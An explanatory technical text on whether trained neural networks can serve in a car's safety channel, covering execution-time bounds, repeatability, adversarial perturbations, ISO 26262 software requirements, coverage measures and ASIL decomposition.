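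Safety engineers therefore ask for the worst-case execution time, the longest that a program can take on a particular computer for any permitted input. Even a long series of measurements can't establish it, because the next run may be slower than any before it. MLPerf Automotive, an industry benchmark for car computers, scores driving networks by their 99.9th-percentile time, which 99.9% of runs do not exceed. Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025), in *MLPerf Automotive*, chose that level partly so that a test would take about a day rather than weeks. At ten frames per second, the remaining 0.1% is one frame every 100 seconds on average, and the score does not limit how late that frame can be.

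To calculate a bound, engineers need a fixed amount of work. Que, Liu and Yao (2026), in *FALCON*, start from the formula

$$T_{\text{wcet}} = T_{\text{host}} + \sum_s \frac{C_s}{f_s} + T_{\text{dma}}$$

where $C_s$ is the number of clock cycles that stage $s$ needs, $f_s$ is its clock frequency, $T_{\text{host}}$ is the time the main processor spends organising the work, and $T_{\text{dma}}$ is the time for moving data. The formula gives a bound only if $C_s$ is the same for every scene and the other two terms have limits of their own.

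Many networks meet the condition on $C_s$ easily because they perform the same multiplications whether the road is empty or full. Their computing time can be easier to bound than that of a hand-written search that runs longer in heavy traffic. Other networks skip parts of the scene, and their computing time varies. Que and colleagues compared two networks that skip empty space. Computing time varied by 1.1% (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) for the network that always processes a fixed number of points, and by 27.5% for the one whose workload depends on the scene. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) also found that cropping camera images to the interesting regions reduces the work but makes the computing time less regular.

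#### Waiting for memory

Even fixed work takes a variable time if programs have to share memory. In most embedded chips, the main processor and the GPU use the same memory, and each request may have to wait behind others. *PairSight* (2026) approximates the time of a GPU operation as

$$T \approx T_{\text{compute}} + N_{\text{miss}}\,(L_{\text{base}} + Q_{\text{shared}})$$

where $N_{\text{miss}}$ is the number of requests that go to the shared cache and memory, $L_{\text{base}}$ is the normal wait for each and $Q_{\text{shared}}$ is the extra wait that other programs cause. If an operation has to wait for 100,000 requests in turn and each takes 100 nanoseconds longer than usual, it finishes 10 milliseconds late. The operation has done nothing differently, and its developers may not know what else will run on the chip.

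Que and colleagues built their system on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits developers can configure for one task. One stage converts camera features into a map seen from above. It always visits 302,558 points and takes about 930,000 clock cycles, which is 4.7 milliseconds at 200 MHz, whatever the scene. With memory traffic included, the stage's median time was 52.5 milliseconds. When other programs deliberately saturated the memory, the slowest of 2,000 frames took 88.7 milliseconds. The calculated bound therefore covers only a small part of the stage's actual running time.

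#### Measurements and remedies from 2025 and 2026

Que and colleagues also timed a standard image classifier for 100,000 frames on several chips. On the Orin NX, an NVIDIA chip whose family includes versions for cars, the slowest frame took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as the median, depending on the power setting and the run. On the FPGA the ratio was 1.44, or 2 when the chip ran the classifier six times per frame. The worst case on Orin kept growing as they measured for longer, so a measured maximum cannot serve as a guarantee. They acknowledge that the test favours the FPGA in some respects, and a GPU configured for real-time work would have made a fairer comparison.

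Part of the variation comes from the main processor, which normally starts each frame's processing on the GPU. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues measured this at NVIDIA in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026). With other programs running on a workstation, one network that usually took about 0.8 milliseconds once took 98 milliseconds, even though its controlling program had a processor core to itself. They moved the control loop onto the GPU, so that each new frame starts its own processing. In a camera-to-display test, this reduced the gap between the fastest and slowest processing times from 1.70 to 0.01 milliseconds. The method does not control competition for cache and memory, and they do not claim that GPU work is inherently deterministic.

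Several networks can also compete for the GPU itself. The simplest remedy is to run them one at a time, which *DARIS* (2025) describes as predictable but wasteful because much of the chip stands idle. Another is to reserve a group of GPU cores for each network. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, tested this on two Orin boards, though the reserved cores still shared memory. On the smaller board, running two networks together pushed the power draw to its limit of about 20 watts. The chip then cut its clock speed by nearly half, and both networks missed deadlines. On the larger board, which allows up to 50 watts, the networks hardly affected each other.

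Dividing the cache between programs is less reliable. On Orin, *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) found that some divisions slowed a vision program more than leaving the cache undivided did.

Power-saving software can also cause missed deadlines, because it lowers clock speeds as far as its timing model predicts the deadline permits. According to *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026), software using a timing model that ignored memory speed missed 25 to 28% of tight deadlines on Orin NX. Measuring the network at the memory speed in use reduced misses to 0.9% or less.

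None of these remedies provides a proven bound for a whole perception system on a GPU. Que and colleagues instead chose to guarantee that some output arrives on time. If a frame is late, a watchdog sends the previous map, shifted to account for the car's movement and marked as old. In three tests of 100,000 frames with a deadline of 100 milliseconds, an output always arrived within 110.2 milliseconds.

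The old map cannot contain a pedestrian who first appeared in the late frame. The tests also used the repeated image classifier as a stand-in, because the full network needs about 1.3 seconds per frame on that chip. The full network recognised only 14.8% of the map cells that pedestrians occupied, which Que and colleagues say is far below what a braking function needs. A network can therefore meet the timing requirement and still be too inaccurate to use for braking.

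### Behaviour that engineers can predict from the design

Suppose a hand-written checker brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than the car's stopping distance, say 25 metres at 20 m/s. An engineer knows that the checker will not brake for an obstacle at 31.7 metres, even without testing that distance. A small measurement error changes the decision only near 25 metres, and the engineer can add a margin there.

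An image network has boundaries too, but nobody can read them from the weights. Forsberg and colleagues give the example of a 512-by-512-pixel colour image in which each pixel can have $2^{24}$ colours. The number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits, so training and testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Forsberg and colleagues conclude that engineers can describe such a network's function only statistically, even though they had called it deterministic in the first sense.

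#### How a small change can flip a detection

A simplified detector shows how an almost invisible change can remove a pedestrian. Suppose it multiplies each of 100,000 brightness values by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Each weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, brightness runs from 0 to 255, and the detector reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. One image scores 60, so the detector reports the pedestrian.

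If the brightness is lowered by one level wherever the weight is positive and raised by one level wherever the weight is negative, each change reduces the score by only 0.001, but 100,000 changes reduce it by 100. The new score is −40 and the pedestrian is no longer detected, though a person would see no difference between the images.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.3, so testing with ordinary camera noise would be very unlikely to reveal the problem. Real networks chain many such sums together with other functions in between, but they often respond similarly to small changes.

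Researchers have produced such failures in real networks many times, usually by searching for the harmful change, which they call an adversarial attack. The National Academies report that stickers on real objects can also fool vision systems. On RobustBench, a well-known test of resistance to these attacks, accuracy under attack had not risen much above 70%.

Attacks are rare on the road, but ordinary disturbances can also be harmful. Que and colleagues blurred the camera images, spreading each point by about one pixel. The network's accuracy score, which measures how well its map overlaps with the true one, fell from 28.9 to 13.8 out of 100. Doubling the exposure reduced it only to 23.4. This difference would be hard to predict from the network's weights.

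The blurred images took no longer to process, and the network would produce the same poor map from them each time. Neither a repeatable function nor a bound on computing time protects against this kind of error.

For some networks, researchers can prove that no change to the input below a certain size will alter the output. The National Academies consider these methods too restrictive and find that they do not scale to large networks. Researchers also can't prove that a network recognizes cars correctly, because nobody has a formula for "this image contains a car". Developers therefore have to rely on testing, but rare failures are hard to find that way.

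Predictability is a matter of degree. A hand-written program with a million lines can surprise the programmers who wrote it, and engineers can examine a tiny network with three inputs quite thoroughly. But engineers can usually trace a failure in even a large program to a particular rule and correct it. If a large image network fails, they can retrain it and test it again, but they won't know in advance what else the retraining will change.

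### Planners that sample

Some networks do include a random step. A diffusion planner, for instance, starts from random numbers and turns them into a trajectory over several rounds of correction. Other planners build a trajectory piece by piece, drawing each piece at random according to probabilities the network calculates. Sampling is useful because there is often more than one reasonable way to drive, such as passing a parked van or waiting behind it. But the planner may then produce different trajectories from exactly the same scene, so it lacks even the first property.

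Developers can restore that property by fixing the seed. Computers generate most "random" numbers with a formula, and the seed is its starting value. The same seed gives the same sequence of numbers, so the scene and the seed determine the trajectory. If the car records both, along with any other state the planner uses, engineers can replay a decision.

A seed does not fix the order of additions, however. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducible by Seed?* with six image generators on three types of GPU. Exact repetitions gave identical images. But when they kept the seed and processed an image in a batch with others instead of alone, most of the generators produced a different image, because the batch size changes how the GPU arranges its additions. For one model, all 100 images changed, many of them visibly.

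In another model, always choosing the most probable next piece removed the random draw, but the images still changed about as much as with random sampling. A tiny rounding difference can alter one early choice, and every later choice builds on it.

Storing numbers as 8-bit integers did not reliably help either, unlike in the Raspberry Pi experiment. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra had converted both the weights and the data passing between layers, but Conde and colleagues generally converted only the weights, which leaves floating-point sums in the calculation.

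Image generators are an imperfect guide to driving planners, which produce far smaller outputs. A car can also avoid the main cause of variation by always processing the same number of inputs with the same software on the same chip. The exact repetitions by Conde and colleagues suggest that a fixed seed would work under those conditions. A fixed seed would offer less assurance if a developer tested the planner on a large server and then installed it on a different chip in the car.

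The more serious limit is that fixing the seed makes the planner's mistakes repeatable but no less frequent. Suppose that in a certain kind of scene, one sampled trajectory in a thousand cuts too close to a cyclist. With a fixed seed, the planner will always make that mistake in some exact scenes and never in others. Since every real scene is slightly different, the fleet will still make it roughly once in a thousand such encounters. A fixed seed can even mislead testers, who may run a scene a hundred times and see the same safe trajectory every time. To learn how often the planner errs, they have to vary both the seed and the scene.

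Sampling need not make the computing time unpredictable, since a planner that always performs ten rounds of correction does a fixed amount of work. But if a planner keeps drawing new trajectories until the checker accepts one, its computing time has no upper bound unless the designer limits the number of attempts.

### What people mean by "probabilistic"

An ordinary frozen network gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. *Achieving ASIL Compliance in Automotive AI Systems*, an article by the chip-design company Arteris, makes the common claim that AI systems are "fundamentally probabilistic" and "non-deterministic". Taken literally, that is true only of networks with a random step.

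The article's explanation points to the fourth property, because it contrasts networks, which it describes as black boxes, with systems whose behaviour engineers can fully analyse and verify. The article also recommends running the same computation on two AI chips and comparing the results. That works well only if the network is repeatable, since two chips that gave different random answers would constantly raise false alarms.

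The National Academies word this more carefully, attributing error rates partly to the "inherently statistical nature" of learned components. They mean that a network learns patterns from a sample of data and will be wrong in some fraction of new cases. A frozen network is either right or wrong in any one scene, so the fraction describes its performance over many scenes.

"Probabilistic" can also refer to the output. A detector may report a pedestrian with a probability of 0.93, but it calculates that number by fixed arithmetic, so it will report 0.93 again for the same image. The number is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 93% of the objects with that score are pedestrians. Some methods of estimating uncertainty do use chance. In Monte Carlo dropout, which Forsberg and colleagues discuss, the computer runs the network several times with randomly chosen units switched off and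 measures how much the answers vary.

These distinctions affect which remedy a designer should choose. Integer arithmetic, fixed seeds and reserved processor cores address repeatability and timing, and an engineer can check whether they have worked. None of them lets anyone know in advance what a safety channel will do in an unfamiliar scene, which is the assurance Törngren and colleagues want.

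## What ISO 26262 asks of software and where a trained network fails

Engineers who want a predictable safety channel usually cite ISO 26262, which sets out its software requirements in Part 6 (current edition 2018). Part 6 arranges development as a V. Down the left side, developers turn safety requirements into an architecture, divide it into units (the smallest pieces they can test alone) and write the code. Up the right side, they verify the units, then the integrated software, then the software in its target environment. Each step has to match the one before it, so that an assessor can trace a line of code back to the hazard that made it necessary.

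Many requirements come with a table that grades each method separately for each ASIL. The grade "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against.

Two pieces of software show how the chain works. One is a hand-written rule that requests emergency braking if an obstacle is in the lane and its distance $d$ satisfies

$$d \le v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

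where $v$ is the car's speed, $t$ the time the system needs to react and $a$ the braking it can achieve. At 20 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², the rule brakes for anything within 27 metres. The other is a frozen network that reports pedestrians in camera images. The comparison is a little unfair, because the rule gets the obstacle's distance ready-made from another component, while the network has the much harder job of recognising people. Some of the differences therefore come from the task and would remain if programmers wrote the detector by hand.

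### From the hazard to a requirement

Developers start by writing software safety requirements for every function whose failure could violate a safety requirement of the wider system. ISO's examples include bringing the system to a safe state and monitoring the application software for failures, which are the two jobs of a safety channel.

For the braking rule, the inequality is the requirement. It covers every speed and distance, including those that nobody will ever test.

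No formula fully specifies what the detector should do. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) traces much of the conflict between neural networks and the standard to this gap. The left side of the standard's V model assumes that developers can specify a component's behaviour completely and check each refinement against the specification. A training set can't serve as that specification because it is finite, while a specification covers every possible input. Training can't replace verification either, because it only fits the network to the examples.

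Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, tried to write the missing specification of a pedestrian. They wrote that an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and upright, is almost certainly a pedestrian. But this description leaves out a person in a wheelchair or one whose head is hidden behind a sign. It also depends on "leg" and "head", which are as hard to define in terms of pixels as "pedestrian" is.

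They conclude that developers should write the strongest partial specification they can. It might include a height limit, since anything eight feet tall or more is almost certainly not a pedestrian. It might also list changes that should make no difference to the answer:

$$F(g(I)) = F(I)$$

Here $F$ is the detector, $I$ is an image and $g$ is a change such as adding snow. A tester can check this on thousands of images without defining what a pedestrian is. But a detector that misses the same person with and without snow passes the check, and the height limit only removes false alarms. Neither helps much when the network consistently misses a pedestrian, which is the error that matters most in a safety channel.

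Alongside the partial specification, Salay and Czarnecki ask for written requirements on the data, which should represent the most dangerous situations best. The data has a lot to cover. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) cites a catalogue of 1,470 separate hazards that can affect computer vision.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the requirement. Salay and Czarnecki contrast "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" with "detect obstacles within 10 meters". They consider the second fully specifiable because suitable sensors and signal processing can measure whether something is there. It is also stricter, since every pedestrian is an obstacle. Their view may be optimistic, because sensors would also detect a drifting plastic bag, and a car that brakes for it meets the requirement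 but creates a different danger.

### Architecture and unit design

In the architecture, developers divide the software into small components with clear functions and interfaces. The braking rule is a single unit that takes a few numbers and outputs one request. A pedestrian detector can also be a component with a clean interface, but developers can't divide it further into parts with clear functions. Its layers are steps in a calculation, and none is assigned a task such as finding legs. Even if engineers find a part that seems to do that task, retraining on slightly different data can move or remove it.

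Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard not encourage end-to-end networks. When one network does all the driving, an assessor has no separately developed units to examine.

Developers also build protection against errors into the architecture. Salay and Czarnecki list the 2011 edition's mechanisms for detecting errors, including range checks, plausibility checks, external monitors and diverse software. Developers can put most of these around a network much as they would around ordinary code, although a plausibility check is only as good as the partial specification behind it.

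The 2011 edition has ten principles for the design of software units, including initialising variables, limiting the use of pointers and avoiding recursion. The braking rule can follow all ten, and so can the program that runs the network, which consists mostly of loops that multiply and add. But the principles don't cover the weights, which determine whether the car detects a pedestrian.

Aircraft engineers have the same difficulty. Forsberg and colleagues distinguish requirements written without knowledge of a component's internal structure from those derived from that structure, and find that a network needs a different approach for the second kind. They point to a proposed aviation process that puts the training, validation and test data under the same control as the rest of the design.

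### Reviewing the result

Reviewers can compare the code for the braking rule with the formula. They would probably notice if a programmer wrote $v/2a$ instead of $v^2/2a$, a mistake that would cut the braking part of the calculated distance at 20 m/s from 25 metres to 1.25.

A reviewer who sees a weight of 0.0137 in a neural network cannot tell whether it should be 0.0139. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) note in *Safely Entering the Deep* that a network can have hundreds of millions of weights, and they consider source code review inapplicable to it.

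The 2011 edition lists eight methods for verifying a unit's design and code. Walk-throughs and inspections depend on people understanding what they read. Formal verification doesn't, but it needs a property to prove, and developers have only a partial specification to take one from. Some researchers instead try to generate explanations of a network's outputs. Salay and Czarnecki warn that an explanation counts as safety evidence only if it describes the calculation that the network performed. Some systems learn to produce the reasons a person would give, which can sound convincing even when they are unrelated to that calculation.

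### Why full code coverage means so little

Testers also have to judge whether they have tested enough. ISO 26262 has them measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that the tests have exercised. Low coverage suggests that tests are missing or that the code does something nobody intended, so developers have to add tests or justify the gap. Verifysoft's *ISO 26262 Road Vehicles*, a page by a maker of coverage tools, gives the grades for three measures:

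| Measure | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Branch coverage | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| MC/DC | + | + | + | ++ |

Statement coverage is complete when every statement has run at least once, and branch coverage when every decision has gone each way. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), as NASA defines it, also requires tests to show that each condition within a decision independently affects the outcome.

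The braking rule has one decision with two conditions, and three tests cover it:

1. An obstacle is in the lane at 10 metres, and the rule brakes. Every statement has now run.
2. An obstacle is in the lane at 60 metres, and the rule does not brake. The decision has now gone both ways.
3. An obstacle is beside the lane at 10 metres, and the rule does not brake. Changing only the distance or only the position has now changed the outcome, so MC/DC is complete.

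Even for this rule, full coverage doesn't prove that the code is right. Suppose the programmer typed 12 m/s² instead of 8. The rule would not trigger until the obstacle was 18.7 metres away, too late to stop, but it would still pass all three tests. A test at 26 metres would expose the mistake, and testers know to test near there because the requirement puts the boundary at 27 metres.

A single photograph of an empty road makes the network run every multiplication and addition, which completes statement coverage. Many networks also replace negative sums with zero, which involves a decision. The photograph will almost certainly produce sums of both signs, so it completes branch coverage too. Because the decision has only one condition, the photograph also completes MC/DC, the most demanding measure in the table, without containing a pedestrian.

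If the developers then replaced the trained weights with random ones and ran the test again, the coverage report would still show 100%, although the network could no longer recognise anything. Coverage measures how much of the code the test runs, but the network's behaviour depends on the weights, which the code reads as data. The simplified detector described earlier would run exactly the same instructions on the image in which it detected a pedestrian and on the altered image in which it no longer did.

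Researchers have proposed coverage measures for the network itself. Salay and Czarnecki cite neuron coverage, which records the units that the tests have activated, and a version of MC/DC adapted to networks. These measures do depend on the weights, but tests can satisfy them while exercising very little of the network's behaviour. A network with 1,000 units, each either on or off, has up to $2^{1000}$ combinations. Two images could be enough to show every unit both on and off, leaving almost all the combinations untried.

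### What a failed test means

Many testing methods also apply well to neural networks. Testers can check a network's interfaces and its use of memory and processing time. They can also inject faults, for instance by changing weights at random, to see how the rest of the system handles them.

Salay and Czarnecki infer from ISO 26262's testing requirements that every test failure is serious, at every ASIL, and must be assessed individually. A small failure rate is acceptable in hardware but not in software, because programmers can correct any software error they know about. A detector that misses the pedestrian in 50 of 10,000 test images has 50 known errors, and retraining the network to correct them may introduce others.

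Passing a test is also weaker evidence for a network than for the braking rule, because the network may have given the right answer for the wrong reason, like the classifier that recognised bears partly by the snow. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose that developers analyse why the network passed or failed.

### Where the standard is about timing and repeatability

Part 6 does require developers to consider timing constraints when they specify software safety requirements. ISO's example is an execution or reaction time derived from how fast the whole system must respond. In the braking rule, this constraint is the 0.1 seconds for processing. If processing took 0.3 seconds, the car would have to start reacting at 31 metres instead of 27.

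Timing also matters when several programs share a computer. An annex to Part 6 covers freedom from interference, meaning that a fault in one software element must not disturb another. *Software Architecture Methods and Mechanisms for Timing Error and Failure Detection* (2013) compares two ways of detecting such disturbances in car computers that run software of mixed criticality. Deadline monitoring checks whether a task finished on time, while execution-time monitoring checks how long it occupied the processor. A safety channel that shares a chip with the main channel may need both, because a checker with no fault can still miss its deadline while waiting for another program.

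ISO 26262 comes closest to requiring repeatable results in its criteria for choosing a programming language. The language needs an unambiguous definition, and coding guidelines should exclude constructs that different compilers could interpret differently. The previous edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2011), also listed support for real-time software among these criteria, but the corresponding list in the 2018 edition omits it.

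A frozen network can satisfy most of this, although guaranteeing a time limit on a GPU remains difficult. It has trouble meeting the requirements for a complete specification, a traceable path from hazard to code, an implementation that people can review, and tests whose completeness someone can judge. When people say that ISO 26262 requires determinism, they mostly mean these requirements, and they are using the word in the sense of predictable behaviour, one of its four meanings.

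### Counting the methods that still apply

Salay and colleagues were among the first to go through the software part of ISO 26262 technique by technique. They counted 75 techniques in the 2011 edition, of which 34 apply to individual units. They assumed that programmers write the architecture and that machine learning is used only within units, then sorted the 34 by whether they work unchanged for machine learning, need adapting or do not apply.

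Roughly 14 of the 34 techniques (about 40%) did not apply at all, such as the rule against using a variable name for two purposes, which has no counterpart in a trained model. Techniques that treat the unit as a black box, such as testing at the boundaries of the input range, mostly worked unchanged. Highly recommended techniques did comparatively well, but mainly at the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower.

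In the 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods in the same edition. The difference of eight probably comes from the eight topics for coding guidelines, which they now included. This time they calculated how much of the standard's verification and testing survives each of two obstacles, the lack of a specification and the lack of an implementation that people can interpret. For each ASIL $a$ the score is

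$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)}$$

where $C(m)$ is 1 if method $m$ remains usable and 0 if it does not, and $R(m,a)$ is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. If a table had two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, and only one of the highly recommended ones remained usable, the score would be 2 out of 5, or 0.4. The averages over the four ASILs were:

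| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Verification here means checking the design and code, so it is affected most when nobody can interpret them. Testing is hardly affected by that, but half of its methods can't be used without a specification to test against.

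A pedestrian detector has both problems, and the table does not include that case. A method would have to work despite both, so the scores could be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

These figures count all methods equally, although some are more valuable than others. Radlak and colleagues point out that the 2017 analysis does not examine how well the techniques that still apply catch the new kinds of failure. For example, closed-box testing counts as fully applicable, but it covers only a tiny fraction of an image network's possible inputs.

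In networks' favour, Salay and colleagues concluded that machine learning introduces no unique failures at the component level. Bad training data or a poorly chosen network structure can only cause a wrong output for some input, as most programming errors do. Existing methods for analysing the consequences of a failure therefore still work, even where the methods for preventing it do not.

### Proposals for changing the standard

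Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard should state the purpose of each technique instead of its details. For example, the rule on variable names exists to make code clearer, so the standard could require accepted ways of increasing clarity and let network developers find their own. They also wanted separate requirements for functions, such as perception, that developers probably cannot specify completely. For high ASILs, they doubted that more or better training data would ever reduce errors enough and called for redundancy as well.

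Salay and Czarnecki turned these ideas into draft requirements. Before using machine learning for a safety requirement, developers would have to assess whether ordinary programming could do the job acceptably, and use ordinary programming if it could. Otherwise they would have to choose the most interpretable type of model that could perform the function, and show that every feature it uses has a causal connection to the answer. A pedestrian detector, for example, could not use the average brightness of the image, even if brightness correlated with pedestrians in the data.

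The first of these requirements would often keep networks out of a safety channel. Salay and Czarnecki describe a design in which a programmed component detects all objects and alone provides the safety function, while a network refines the driving within the limits this sets. But they also describe a case in which the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to identify which one is a person. Detecting obstacles is not enough in that case, so their requirements would permit a network.

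### The Swedish workshops

Borg and colleagues' project, SMILE, brought together the research institute RISE, Volvo's truck and car companies and two engineering firms. It held six workshops on using deep networks for perception and reviewed the research literature. According to Borg and colleagues, the discussions confirmed that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). They meant the first edition, as the second had not yet been published.

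The workshops used a camera system for detecting animals as their example. The participants wanted it to be robust, with no missed animals or false alarms, even at dusk, in rain or in sun glare. When they tried to define "robust", they usually ended up with "something you can trust". Nobody can test against that definition, and Borg and colleagues called for research on how to specify and verify an acceptable level of robustness. The missing specification was evidently a practical problem for vehicle builders as well as a theoretical one.

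The participants also said they typically choose a network's structure by adjusting a well-known design through trial and error. If an assessor asked why a network has 50 layers, the only justification might be that it worked. The participants stressed that training data must match the camera's position, orientation and aperture, and even the country where the car will drive.

Borg and colleagues recommended safety cages, which are independent monitors that trigger a safe action when the system is about to leave its permitted range. They also recommended testing whole systems in simulation and learning from the aerospace industry. Their workshop evidence comes from a small group of Swedish partners in one project, so it shows what concerned these engineers but not how common those concerns were.

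### What has changed since, and the third edition

The second edition appeared in December 2018. The main changes listed in its foreword include requirements for trucks and motorcycles, guidance for semiconductors, and more guidance on model-based development and software safety analysis, but the list doesn't mention machine learning. The new edition also broadened the clause on unit testing to unit verification and added concurrency to the coding guideline topics, raising their number from eight to nine. The counts by Salay and his co-authors therefore don't transfer exactly to the current text, though their main objections still apply.

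The 2018 edition slightly relaxed the rules for using the tables. For tables whose methods apply together, the 2011 edition required developers to apply every method as recommended and to justify any substitute. Under the 2018 edition, developers can omit methods without justifying each omission separately if they show that they still meet the requirement.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) is still in force. ISO confirmed it in 2024 and has since marked it for revision. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted a third edition no earlier than 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the topics that edition needed to cover.

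The parts of ISO 26262's third edition are at different stages of drafting. Drafts of Part 5, on hardware, and Part 8, on supporting processes, went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026. The comment period on a working draft of Part 9, which covers ASIL decomposition, closed in March 2026. For the software part, DIN's project page lists a working draft that began in October 2024. The draft of Part 8 still excludes "nominal performance" from its scope, as the 2018 edition does. If the other parts keep that exclusion, the third edition will still leave largely to ISO 21448 the question of how well a working detector detects pedestrians.

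### What IEC 61508 says about AI

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems in many industries. Radlak and colleagues report that IEC 61508 explicitly recommends against using artificial intelligence algorithms. They mention this in passing and do not say there which algorithms, uses or safety levels the recommendation covers, details that would matter for a frozen detector.

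In IEC 61508, a recommendation against a technique is weaker than a ban, and car makers work to ISO 26262 instead. The lowest grade in ISO 26262's Part 6 tables is neutral, so no grade discourages a method. An engineer can cite IEC 61508 as a sign of the safety profession's caution about AI, but not as a rule that excludes networks from cars.

### The argument for exclusion

The case for keeping networks out of the safety channel on the basis of ISO 26262 has five premises:

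1. The safety channel carries the safety requirement, so its software inherits the ASIL, which can be as high as D when nobody is supervising.
2. Software with an ASIL has to meet the requirements of Part 6.
3. Those requirements depend on a complete specification and on an implementation that people can check against it.
4. A trained perception network has neither.
5. No other evidence gives the same confidence.

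If all five hold, a trained perception network does not belong in the safety channel.

Premise 1 depends partly on the design, because ASIL decomposition can divide a requirement between two elements and lower the ASIL of each. Premise 3 is a fair reading of the V-model. Premise 4 is true of a pedestrian detector, but half of it, the lack of a complete specification, has little to do with networks. A hand-written detector would also lack one and would probably perform worse. Banning networks solves that problem only if the designers also give the safety channel an easier task, such as detecting obstacles of any kind.

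Defenders of networks usually challenge premise 2, since compliance with ISO 26262 is flexible. Developers may replace a listed method with another if they explain how the replacement meets the requirement. They may also depart from the requirement itself if they have a rationale for why this is acceptable and somebody has evaluated that rationale under the standard's safety management rules. Radlak and colleagues, who work at the functional safety company exida, argue that the standard leaves room to define equivalent methods for machine learning. They fit the extra work, such as specifying data and analysing a network's weaknesses, into documents the standard already requires, starting with the first description of the vehicle function.

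This reply refutes the claim that ISO 26262 prohibits networks. But a team that is allowed to offer a rationale still has to produce one, so the dispute comes down to premise 5. Code coverage is meant to show that the tests are complete, for example, so a team that wants to replace it has to show this by other means, perhaps by arguing that its test images represent everything the car will encounter. An assessor can then ask how the team knows that no important kind of scene is missing, and nobody has a general answer. Radlak and colleagues explicitly leave out of their proposal the performance levels and pass/fail criteria that the assessor would need to reach a decision.

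Premise 5 could be false for a particular network with a narrow task and unusually good evidence, but its developers have to show this themselves, which becomes harder as the ASIL rises. ISO/PAS 8800 is an attempt to specify what such evidence should contain.

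## Dividing a safety requirement between imperfect channels

The ASIL that a safety channel inherits depends partly on how the designers divide safety requirements between channels. ISO 26262 lets them meet one requirement with two redundant elements, each developed to a lower ASIL than a single element would need. This method, called ASIL decomposition, might lower a neural network's ASIL to one that its developers can meet, or leave the network with no ASIL at all.

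### The permitted splits

Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers decomposition. Engineers write the original level in brackets, so B(D) marks an element developed to ASIL B as its share of an ASIL D requirement. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the splits in which both elements keep an ASIL. *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes* (Parker, Godof and colleagues, 2018) also includes splits in which one element drops to QM.

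| Original ASIL | Both elements keep an ASIL | One element drops to QM |
|---|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D) | D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C) | C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B) | B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | none | A(A) + QM(A) |

Parker and colleagues number the levels from 0 for QM to 4 for ASIL D. A split is valid if the two numbers add up to at least the original level's number. This arithmetic is only a way to remember the rule. Nobody has measured whether two ASIL B programs together are as reliable as one ASIL D program.

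D'Ambrosio and Debouk (2013), who helped develop the standard, warn in *ASIL Decomposition* that companies have used the method in ways that do not all match its intent. One temptation is to take components that already have an ASIL and add up the letters until they reach the target. They also stress that decomposition is meant for systematic failures. It does not lower the ASIL of hardware for random faults.

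The savings from decomposition can be modest. As a rule of thumb, Parker and colleagues assign relative development costs of 10, 20, 40 and 50 to ASIL A, B, C and D. An ASIL D requirement then costs 50 with a single element, 40 with two ASIL B elements, and 50 with either an ASIL C and an ASIL A element or an ASIL D and a QM element. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, architects also decompose a requirement when a complex element cannot meet a high ASIL, or when its developers did not follow ISO 26262. Both reasons may apply to a perception network.

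A safety requirement can be decomposed only if the elements are sufficiently independent and each can satisfy the original requirement by itself, as summarised in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018).

Two elements are independent if a fault in one cannot disable the other and no single cause can disable both. Otherwise, both keep the original ASIL, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains.

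The standalone condition rules out partial solutions. If one detector finds only pedestrians and another finds only vehicles, they cannot share the requirement to avoid both. Developers are allowed to relax the methods for preventing bugs in one element because the other element will still meet the requirement if a bug gets through. This justification holds only if the other element can meet the requirement alone.

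### A QM main channel and an ASIL D safety channel

Suppose a car must not hit an obstacle in its lane, and this requirement is rated ASIL D. If the designers choose D(D) + QM(D), the main channel needs no ASIL for this requirement. It can then be a single end-to-end network that nobody can fully specify or review. The manufacturer can also retrain the network freely, because the safety case does not depend on the network avoiding the obstacle.

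The safety channel then has to detect the obstacle, judge its distance and stop the car, all at ASIL D. Its engineers have to assume that the main channel will drive straight at the obstacle. Every requirement of Part 6 that a trained network struggles to meet applies to the safety channel at the strictest level. The split that gives the main channel complete freedom therefore makes it hardest to use a network in the safety channel.

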